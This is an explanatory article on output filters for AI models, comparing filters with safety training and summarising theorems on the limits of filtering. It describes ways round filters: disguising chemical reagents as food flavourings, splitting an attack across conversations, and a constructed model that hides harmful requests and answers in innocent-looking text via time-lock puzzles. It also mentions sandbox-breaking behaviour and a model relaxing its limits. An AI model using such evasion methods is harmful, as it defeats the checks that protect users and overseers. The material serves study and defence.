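# Output filters for AI models: how they share safety work with training, and why sanitising can break outputs

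## What an output filter does and where it sits

An output filter checks what an AI language model has written. It runs while the model is in use, and it lets the text through, blocks it or changes it before a person reads it or a program acts on it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems after training, describes it as a layer between the model and the end user that blocks or modifies content that breaches a documented policy. The policy may cover content as different as instructions for making weapons and phone numbers.

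Much of the safety work on a model happens earlier, in training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training makes some continuations far less likely, but it does not guarantee that a given text will never appear. Providers therefore put separate checks, including output filters, around the model. Engineers call this defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines it as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others still prevent harm.

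### The path of one request

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant built on a commercial language model. An employee asks how to contact a customer about an order, and the assistant replies, "The order shipped on Tuesday. You can reach Dana Reyes at dana.reyes@example.com." The reply is accurate and harmless, but the shop has a policy against showing customers' email addresses in the chat window, so an output filter might well catch the reply.

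The model's developer began shaping that reply with the training data, long before the employee typed anything. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes how developers use keyword filters and automated classifiers to remove dangerous material from that data. This can remove useful material too, because the biology that helps with vaccines can also help someone modify a pathogen. Only the developer can change this step, and doing so generally requires training the model again. Filtering the training data would also do nothing about Dana's address, because the assistant read it in the shop's order records a second ago.

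Safety training comes next. The developer gives the model examples of declined requests to imitate, then rewards answers that human raters prefer or that another model rates highly against written principles. The trained model declines some requests by itself, and this is called a trained refusal. The developer controls this step too, except that anyone can download an open-weight model and may be able to undo its refusals by training it further on a small set of harmful examples.

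The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The AI developer xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters as separate safeguards. A business that builds on a model usually writes its own system prompt and can change it in minutes. The shop could add a line telling the assistant to withhold contact details. The model would probably comply, but nothing enforces the instruction.

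When the employee's question arrives, an input filter checks it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents this step for Azure OpenAI, a cloud service where a flagged prompt produces an error instead of an answer. The filter finds nothing to flag in this question, so the model generates a reply. The shop can adjust a few settings at this point, such as the maximum length. Whoever operates the model can also read the internal numbers it computes while generating the reply, and one kind of filter depends on them.

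Providers differ in how much control they give customers over the output filter. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails, and AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes the categories, topics and words that customers can choose to catch. Microsoft lets all customers adjust the severity at which its filters act, but they need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each Claude model and each policy area itself, and customers choose what should happen after a refusal, according to its *Refusals and fallback*. Because the filter is separate from the model, a developer can also release one model with different filters for different users.

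In the last step, delivery, the shop's software receives the reply, can run further checks, and displays the result. It should also confirm that the provider's filter ran. On Azure, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, with an error note attached. The employee controls only the wording of the question.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The oldest method is a word list. The filter flags any text that exactly matches a listed word or phrase, such as a swear word or a competitor's name. This method is fast and predictable, but it would miss Dana's address unless somebody had added it to the list.

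A pattern match instead looks for text in a particular format. It is usually written as a regular expression, which can describe an email address as a run of characters, an @ sign, and a domain name with a dot in it. One line of code catches nearly every address, including the shop's own public one, which the policy was not meant to hide.

A filter has to consider the surrounding text to tell those two cases apart. A trained classifier does this by learning from labelled examples, then scoring whether new text belongs to a forbidden category. Google's ShieldGemma classifiers, for instance, range from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes another trained model, which detects personally identifiable information (PII). AWS advises customers to send the detector more than single words or short phrases, because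 a string of digits might be a user's ID or a cryptographic key depending on the context. Customers can also add their own regular expressions for things like booking numbers.

A second language model can also act as a judge. The operator writes the policy as a question, gives the judge the reply, and asks for a yes or a no. The shop might ask whether the reply reveals a customer's private contact details, and note that the shop's own address is fine. This is the easiest method to set up and revise. The drawback is cost, since a judge about as capable as the model it checks could double the bill (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

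Their alternative is a probe. A model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token it processes, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version the probe takes the activations $x_j$ from one layer at each of $n$ tokens, multiplies them by learned weights $w$, averages the results, and adds a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags the text if

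$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right) > \tau .$$

The model has already produced the activations, so the only extra computation is this small sum. Kramár and colleagues apply probes to prompts, and the same method works on answers. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which the shop doesn't have because it rents its model over the internet. A probe also generally needs retraining for each new version of the model.

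The symbol $\tau$ in the formula is the threshold, which any filter that produces a score needs. A lower threshold catches more forbidden text but also flags more harmless text (false positives). A higher one does the reverse. Unless the scores separate the two kinds of text perfectly, no setting removes both errors, so somebody has to decide which error is worse. Product labels can be confusing because high strength can mean a low threshold. In the worked example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at HIGH strength blocks text even when the classifier's confidence is LOW. The same page recommends a trial in detect mode, where the filter records what it would have flagged without changing the text.

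Some developers set the threshold according to the error rate they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for one of their systems so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Other developers apply two thresholds to the score from a probe that needs little compute. Text below the lower threshold passes, text above the upper one is flagged, and text in between goes to a judge that needs much more compute. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, a classifier that labels every token of an answer, has a middle category called "controversial" for text whose harmfulness depends on context. The operator still has to decide whether controversial text passes.

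The text a filter is given matters as much as how it scores that text. The same reply containing Dana's address can be fine when sent to Dana and a leak when sent to a stranger. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers exploiting filters that read only the answer, by having a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. They responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together.

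### Four responses to a flag

Once a filter has flagged the shop's reply, the system can do one of four things with it.

| Response | What the employee receives |
|---|---|
| Pass | The order shipped on Tuesday. You can reach Dana Reyes at dana.reyes@example.com. |
| Block | Sorry, the assistant cannot show this reply. |
| Sanitise | The order shipped on Tuesday. You can reach Dana Reyes at {EMAIL}. |
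| Fall back | A new reply from another model |

In detect mode, the filter records a flagged reply but still passes it on, and the record may be all the operator wants. Blocking withholds the whole reply, so the employee loses the shipping date along with the address.

Sanitising keeps the date. The placeholder {EMAIL} makes the removal obvious. A filter could instead insert a format-preserving substitute, such as the invented address k.lund@example.net, which reads more naturally, but the employee might then write to it. Sanitising suits secrets that appear as a distinct string. AWS offers masking only in its filters for sensitive information, while violent or hateful text can be either blocked or detected. This makes sense because a harmful explanation can run through a whole answer, leaving no single string to remove.

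A fallback passes the blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic recommends a second model for some categories of refusal, and for the rest the refusal stands. A fallback suits cases where the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities, such as finding flaws in software. It suits the shop poorly, because a second model with the same order records would most likely write the same address.

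### Streaming: delay the text or take it back

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending it piece by piece while the model is still writing, so the filter receives unfinished text. If only "dana.reyes@" has arrived, a pattern for complete email addresses can't match it yet. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) distinguishes full detection, which judges the finished answer, from partial detection, which can stop an answer midway.

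*SentGuard* (2026), a filter that checks replies sentence by sentence, comes with simple formulas for the delay. A reply of $N$ tokens at $v$ tokens per second takes $N/v$ seconds to write. One check at the end adds the duration of that check, $D$. If the model pauses for a check after each of $M$ sentences, the total becomes $N/v + MD$. A better design holds each sentence in a buffer and checks it while the model writes the next, which gives

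$$\frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\,\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right).$$

$\Delta$ is how much longer a check takes than writing a sentence. The typical reply in the same paper has 160 tokens in 16 sentence chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, writing the reply takes 3.2 seconds. Pausing for every check raises the total to about 3.8 seconds, while the overlapping design and the single check at the end both finish in about 3.24. With overlapping checks, the first sentence can appear after about a quarter of a second. With the single check, the screen stays blank until the end, which would take a minute for a reply of 3,000 tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that if the filter is slower than the model, the buffer mainly delays the first text, and the rest then appears at roughly the filter's pace.

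The other option is to send text immediately and check it in parallel. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this asynchronous mode. Once the filter finds a violation, it blocks only the text that follows. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that the company's own filtering library waits for checks by default, and warns that with streaming a violation may appear briefly before the check triggers. Microsoft restricts its asynchronous option to customers it has approved.

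An application can remove text from the screen after the filter flags it, but the reader may have already seen it. Masking does not work on text that has already left the server, and AWS does not support it in asynchronous mode. Buffering only partly solves the problem, because if the sixth sentence of a reply triggers the filter, the reader already has the first five. When its classifiers cut off a reply midway, Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it.

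### When a program executes the output

So far, the output has gone to a person. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It outputs a tool call, a program runs the call and returns a result, and the model reads the result and writes the next call. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines agents as pursuing goals with little or no human oversight, so the output often takes effect before anyone reads it.

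Suppose the employee now asks the assistant to email Dana directly. The model produces a structured request that names a mail tool, a recipient and a message, and the recipient is dana.reyes@example.com. If the filter blocks the call, no mail goes out and the agent has to continue without it. If the filter masks the address, the mail tool receives {EMAIL} as the recipient. A person would recognise this as a placeholder, but the tool treats it as a literal address and returns an error. Substituting an invented address may be worse, because the tool accepts it and the message goes to a stranger or nowhere, without an error. If the filter falls back to a different model, that model has to take over a half-finished task.

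An application normally sends the earlier conversation, including the model's replies, with each new request, and Anthropic instructs developers to return the assistant's content as they received it. A filter that alters a reply therefore also alters what the model reads on later turns. If the filter replaces an email address with {EMAIL}, the model sees only the placeholder on the next turn and can't recover the address unless it can look it up again. The agent might even save the placeholder in the customer's file, where other programs will read it. Researchers have measured this kind of damage in controlled experiments.

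AWS's filter for personal data does not check the values a model passes to a tool or the results that come back. In the company's example, a customer's email address stays unmasked when the model passes it to a tool that writes a file. Dana would therefore get her message, but an agent could also copy the shop's whole customer list into a file while the filter masked each address in the chat window.

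## How developers divide safety work between training and filters

When developers release a model, they publish documents describing which kinds of request they trained it to decline and which they built filters for, but few explain their reasons in one place. The most detailed of these documents are system cards, which cover a model's abilities, pre-release tests and safeguards. The division is unusually easy to see in Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, because they are one model with two sets of filters.

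### The Fable and Mythos pair

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a limited group, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported. Version 5.1 of both models followed in September and version 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If Mythos helps with a request and Fable doesn't, the difference comes from the safeguards around the model.

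Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists four areas that the filters on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software)
- much of professional biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design
- distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in order to train another model on them
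- a narrow set of engineering tasks for building large AI models, such as designing accelerator chips

When a filter catches a request in biology or cybersecurity, a fallback to one of Anthropic's Opus models usually answers it.

A filter can also block only part of a topic. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its filters stop it from looking for them in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while an attacker may have only the compiled version. Anthropic accepts that this rule will stop some people with innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

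For cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model. The decision to block depends on both results. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, where it expects the most widespread abuse. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the filters trigger so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model that answers in its place.

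Training covers far more kinds of harm than the filters do. Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the additional production safeguards switched off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses gave no help with the harm. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the figure was 99.53%. In a matching test of harmless but sensitive requests, the model refused none without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Training and the system prompt together therefore handle all but about one in 200 of these harmful requests. That may be good enough for many topics, but it is a poor defence against someone who wants a biological weapon and can keep rephrasing the question.

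The filters also depend on how capable the model is. Unlike Fable 5, Opus 5 does not fall back when asked about biology, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

With version 5.2, Anthropic used training for part of a job it had earlier given to filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes how the company limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising low-level code for accelerator chips. Its performance in those skills stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5, and Anthropic reports no effect on related abilities such as agentic coding. This kind of limit is in the weights, so it applies to Mythos users as well.

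### Who can get looser filters

Security professionals apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has had three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a vulnerability is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Up to 75 |
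| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and describes its security work. The Red Team tier has stricter evidence requirements. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a year-old registration, at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks. It reviews Specialized applications with the US government.

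Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and work for clients needs separate approval. No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

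Looser filters generally come with closer monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default, although some are exempt. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that permit more biology.

In May 2025, before Fable, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its output classifiers after checking them by hand. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as similar to Anthropic's.

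Anthropic warns approved users that classifiers may still block work their tier allows, and that the model itself may also refuse it. Loosening a classifier for one account is easy, but it doesn't change the refusals trained into the model.

### Removing knowledge from an open-weight model

Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, could not rely on filters for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights within weeks, after which anyone could run it without Moonshot's filters. The company therefore tried to make the model itself worse at hacking.

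According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material about finding vulnerabilities from the text for mid-training (a stage between the first broad training and the final tuning) and from the simulated tasks on which the model practises in reinforcement learning. It kept the general coding tasks.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports how the safety measures affected scores on Moonshot's internal test, in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. The released model's failure rate was twice as high, at 19% compared with 9.5%, but it still succeeded about four times out of five. It also outperformed its predecessor, so the safety measures undid only part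 of the progress between versions.

A likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and debugging one, and Moonshot chose to keep that skill. It also stated a modest aim, which was to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can be very good at hacking and still meet that standard, as long as a stronger model already exists.

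Moonshot had to get this right before release, because a developer has much less ability to restrict access, watch for misuse or update the safeguards once people have copies of the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Weakening the model also hinders defenders, who download the same version as attackers, although Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention.

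### Training a model to give the safe part of an answer

Removing training data takes away an ability, while training a model to refuse only withholds the answer. OpenAI introduced a third kind of training, called safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It aims to make the model answer as fully as it safely can.

Older refusal training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply in full or decline. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works badly for dual-use questions, where the same words could come from a professional or an attacker. One of its examples is a request to calculate the energy needed to ignite a firework mixture. A full answer might help someone build a bomb, but a refusal is useless to someone running a fireworks display.

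Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, and graders score its safety $s$ and its helpfulness $h$, each between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s .$$

As an invented example, suppose a complete set of ignition calculations gets $h = 1$ but $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that leaves out the calculations but explains which manufacturer's data and safety standards to consult might get $s = 1$ and $h = 0.6$, for a reward of 0.6. Over many rounds, the training favours the most useful answer that stays within the policy. OpenAI found that the method made models safer on dual-use questions and more helpful overall, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

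A sanitising filter tries to do something similar after the answer is written. It cuts out a passage but leaves the surrounding sentences, which were written to go with it. A model trained on safe-completions can write the whole answer without the dangerous part from the start. This training is less suited to the shop's email addresses in the earlier example, because an email address isn't dangerous in itself and the rule against showing it comes from one customer. A filter or a line in the system prompt makes more sense there.

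With partial answers, it is hard to decide where the safe part ends. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the model was asked for the dose of a drug to inject. It declined to name one, but then gave specific details on injecting more safely. Many answers of this type discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still flagged them for their procedural detail under its deliberately strict grading. A reader who works in harm reduction might well consider them acceptable.

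OpenAI also kept its filters. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage filter for biology, in which a fast classifier picks out text about biology and a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer is in a forbidden category. Google gave developers more control. According to its 2025 documentation, developers using the Gemini API, the service through which programs use Google's models, could choose how strictly to filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Such choices are useful because a novelist's writing tool and a children's homework app need different rules on violence. No product needs an exception for child abuse, and developers could not turn off Google's blocks on a few core harms, such as content that endangers children.

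### Training and filtering compared

| | Training | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Needs a new version of the model | Weeks for a retrained classifier, with the same model |
| Exceptions for vetted users | None without a second model | Possible for each account |
| Context | The conversation and everything the model has read | Whatever the operator passes on, possibly across several requests |
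| Added cost per request | Almost none | Some computation every time |
| When someone else holds the weights | Removed knowledge takes effort to restore, but further training can undo refusals | The new host decides whether to have any |

Developers can update filters within weeks. When Fable 5 went on sale, almost all biology questions were blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology for the classifier, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data made from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests. Developers can also add filters to address newly found weaknesses. When Fable 5 returned in July after a withdrawal, it had a new classifier against a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that Amazon researchers had identified, according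 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Retraining a model is no longer very slow compared with changing a filter, since new versions of Fable arrived ten to twelve weeks apart. The bigger drawback is that retraining can disturb behaviour that was fine before. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 94.67% of harmful requests safely, against 96.94% for Fable 5. By contrast, Anthropic could carry over the biological safeguards from Fable 5. But quick filter changes can cause problems for customers. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback, so a request that works today might fail next month on the same model.

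Exceptions for approved users are easier to manage with a filter than with training. When a user writes "I am authorised to test this system", the model can't check the user's documents and has to guess whether the claim is true. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept such claims without proof. With a filter, a separate office can check the documents once and change a setting on the user's account. The developer could instead train a second, more permissive model for approved users, but it would then have to test and maintain two models.

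The model reads the whole conversation, which should help it judge intent. But Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it set earlier in a long exchange, and was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona when a user called it an academic exercise. A filter can read the same material. Anthropic's filters cover files, search results and stored memories, so a web page can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

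Neither training nor filters help much when an attacker spreads a task over separate conversations. Outside testers obtained pieces of an attack from Fable 5.1 by requesting each as a harmless or educational task, without revealing the goal. A system that monitors an account over time has a better chance of detecting this than a model with access to only one conversation, and the safeguards on version 5.2 check for patterns across requests.

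A trained model can decline a request on its own, but a filter adds to running costs because it is a second program that has to examine every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. Filters can also inconvenience users. At launch, Fable 5's filters activated in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of those users had asked for nothing dangerous.

In September 2026 Ansari sorted twenty ways to govern a model in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated how ready each was. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen. The ratings measure whether the technology is available. According to a separate analysis of whom the methods would stop, that readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a state with strong technical resources that runs the model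 itself.

Ansari also found that fine-tuning, meaning further training by someone else, removes the enforcement measures inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. This gives filters an advantage, but only against people who use the platform. Someone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, because they would have to teach it to the model again.

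### The case for relying on each

The argument for training is strongest when the developer will lose control of the model, either by publishing the weights or because someone steals them. An attacker who gets past Fable's filters reaches the full abilities of Mythos, because the filters leave those abilities in the model. Removing them in training, before release, leaves less for an attacker to reach. Training is also better suited to ordinary conversations that need judgement. A good answer to someone in distress or with a delicate medical question depends on tone and detail, and a filter that only passes or blocks answers can do little about either.

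The objection is that dangerous knowledge is rarely separate from useful knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A model that knew nothing about toxins would be little help with such work. Moonshot had the opposite problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It protected the model's general coding ability, and much of the model's hacking ability survived too.

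Anthropic's main argument for filters is that they let it release a model sooner. It knew that the first biology filter was far too broad, but it estimated that waiting for a precise one would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months. It could correct an overly broad filter later, whereas the harm from a biological weapon would be permanent. The argument is sound provided the filter works, but it means that biologists bear most of the burden of a launch that mainly benefited other users. Fable 5.1 still blocked much professional biology in September, and 5.2 does too.

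The choice between training and filters therefore depends mainly on whether the developer will keep the weights on its own servers and whether it can separate the dangerous ability from the useful one before release. When a hosted model's dangerous abilities also have legitimate uses, the Fable arrangement looks better to defenders and scientists than removing those abilities, provided that verification works and the weights stay secure. A developer of open-weight models can only use training or decide not to release the model.

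### What release documents cannot show

System cards are good evidence of what a developer built but weaker evidence that it works. The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe one layer at a time. The 94.67% and 99.53% results come from tests without the production filters, while the tests of the cybersecurity filters use different requests and a different measure of success. Readers can't multiply these figures to get the chance that a harmful request succeeds against the whole system, because the requests that get past the model may also get past the filter.

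Counts of blocks are also easy to misread. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that 5.2 stopped blocking were false positives. But a more lenient filter would produce the same drop, so readers also need to know what the filter caught and missed. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in one of Anthropic's tests, but that doesn't show how well they would detect attacks the test didn't include.

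Safety scores also depend on how answers are graded. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of Anthropic's system cards, noticed that version 5.2 had got worse on some measures of harmlessness. He suspected that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. Readers would need to see the model's answers, not just the published percentages, to check this.

Comparing developers is harder still because they measure different things. Moonshot measured how often a model could exploit software, and OpenAI scored the safety and usefulness of written answers. Anthropic's figures include harmless responses, blocked attacks and interrupted sessions. None of these figures measures how many attacks would have happened without the safeguard, and a developer has no record of what people do with open weights on their own machines.

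## What theory and arithmetic say about filters

A developer's tests can't show whether a better filter would catch everything. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists, there are models that no low-compute input filter can make safe, and models whose harmful answers no practical output filter can detect. A small error rate also means little until the operator multiplies it by real traffic, which takes only basic probability.

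### A puzzle that takes time to solve

Both proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message to the future. Making a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a fixed number of steps that must be done one after another, so running many computers in parallel doesn't help.

Their version uses repeated squaring. The maker picks two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and multiplies them to get $n$. The maker then publishes $n$ and a random number $r$. The solution is

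$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to square $r$, take the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times. The maker has a shortcut, because anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can replace the enormous exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

As a small example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 6$, so that $n = 77$. The solver squares $r$ six times modulo $n$ and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides $2^6 = 64$ by $6 \times 10 = 60$, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4 = 16$ directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large $t$, the maker still finishes almost at once, while the solver may need days.

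The maker can use the solution as a key to encrypt a message, which then stays secret until somebody has done the work. Cryptographers have used the method for decades without finding a shortcut for solvers, so they believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

### The theorem on input filters

In the first theorem, a filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its designers may query the model as often as they like while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model. It must also accept ordinary prompts, which rules out a filter that rejects everything.

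The speed gap is realistic. Ball and colleagues point out that Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. If a filter were as capable as the model, the operator could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key, then processes the puzzle and the encrypted request so that they look like random bits. Language models use random bits to choose between possible next words, so the attacker feeds these bits to a model that writes ordinary prompts, in place of real randomness. The result might be a polite question about a late parcel. The receiving model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without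 the solution the bits look random.

Working backwards is hard because different random bits can produce the same result. Suppose the prompt-writing model gives a certain token a probability of 1/4. Two random bits can decide whether to choose it, with 00 selecting the token and 01, 10 and 11 rejecting it. A reader who sees that the token is missing can't tell which of the three patterns occurred. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the leftover randomness, $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, into the choice of the next token. The reader can then use later tokens to work out what the earlier ones left uncertain.

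The formal statement is in an earlier version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. It starts with any model $M$ and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For these there exist an attacker and a modified model $M'$ with the following properties:

- The attacker's disguised prompts get almost exactly the answers from $M'$ that $M$ would give to the undisguised requests.
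- $M'$ behaves exactly like $M$ on nearly all innocent prompts.
- If repeated squaring has no shortcut, no filter that runs in far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps can do much better than guessing which prompts are disguised. Here $t$ is roughly the model's running time per token and $\varepsilon$ is some constant between 0 and 1.

This result is limited because $M'$ is a model that somebody built to look for hidden puzzles. Gluch, who co-wrote the paper, said in a lecture at MIT in April 2026 that the theorem does not imply that any given deployed model is open to the attack, according to the notes by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), *Lecture 18*. Once somebody has built the hidden behaviour into a model, any user who knows the method could trigger it, because the attacker and $M'$ need no shared password.

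The constant $\varepsilon$ matters too. If it were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters that take far fewer than a million. It would not cover a filter that uses a tenth as many steps as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

A stronger result holds if the attacker and the model share a secret key. The attacker can then encrypt the request directly, without a puzzle, and no filter that runs in polynomial time will detect it, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already relies on this assumption.

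### The theorem on output filters

An output filter has more information than a filter that sees only the prompt, because it also sees the answer. In the second theorem it may also run for longer than the model. But the harm in an answer depends on what happens later, outside the conversation. Ball and colleagues represent this harm with a measure $H$, which scores harmless answers zero and worse answers higher. Neither the model nor the filter has access to $H$ while the model is in use, although both may have learned from examples of its scores.

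In the second theorem's proof, the model makes the puzzle and hides it in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking answer. Making a puzzle is quick however long the solution takes, so the model can make $t$ too large for either it or the filter to solve the puzzle. The second theorem therefore covers filters more powerful than the model. In the first theorem, the model had to solve the puzzle itself, which limited how hard the puzzle could be.

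For every model $M$ and every prompt $x$, there exist a model $M'$, about as fast as $M$, and a harmfulness measure $H'$ such that $M'$ answers every harmful request with output that is harmful according to $H'$. If time-lock puzzles exist, no polynomial-time filter can distinguish these answers from the ones $M$ gives to $x$.

Calling an answer harmful may seem odd if nobody could ever open the puzzle inside it, so the 2025 version allows a smaller $t$. A recipient might then need a day of computing to recover a set of hidden instructions, while a chat filter has a fraction of a second. A filter that ran for a day could also open the puzzle, so the guarantee becomes weaker as the example becomes more realistic.

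Ball and colleagues are also free to choose $H'$ in their theorem, and they pick one that is hard to evaluate. Many real policies are easy to check, such as whether a reply contains an email address, and they accept that output filters are trivial to build in such cases. They have in mind something like a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. The answer's wording must also be flexible enough to hold a puzzle, so the theorem doesn't cover a one-word reply or a single tool call with only a few permitted values.

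### Filters that rewrite prompts

Ball and colleagues' third theorem covers filters that can edit text, and so could scramble a hidden message without finding it. The theorem uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in text that only someone with the right key can detect. In their construction, the attacker's prompt contains a watermark, and a model with the same key gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the pattern. If the watermark survives a certain class of edits, a filter restricted to those edits must either reject the prompt or let the watermark through.

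No known watermark survives every possible edit, and deleting the whole prompt would remove it. The result is therefore about filters that roughly preserve a prompt's meaning. The paper's introduction also mentions filters that modify outputs, but the theorem covers only prompts, so it doesn't show whether sanitising an answer would destroy a message hidden in it.

### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

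AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs in complexity theory and cryptography in 2026, so the assumptions behind these proofs need checking, though no published result breaks them.

OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve, but neither theorem assumes it. An algorithm can also be faster than exponential and still be far too slow for a filter. Such algorithms have existed for factoring for decades, and cryptographers deal with them by using longer numbers.

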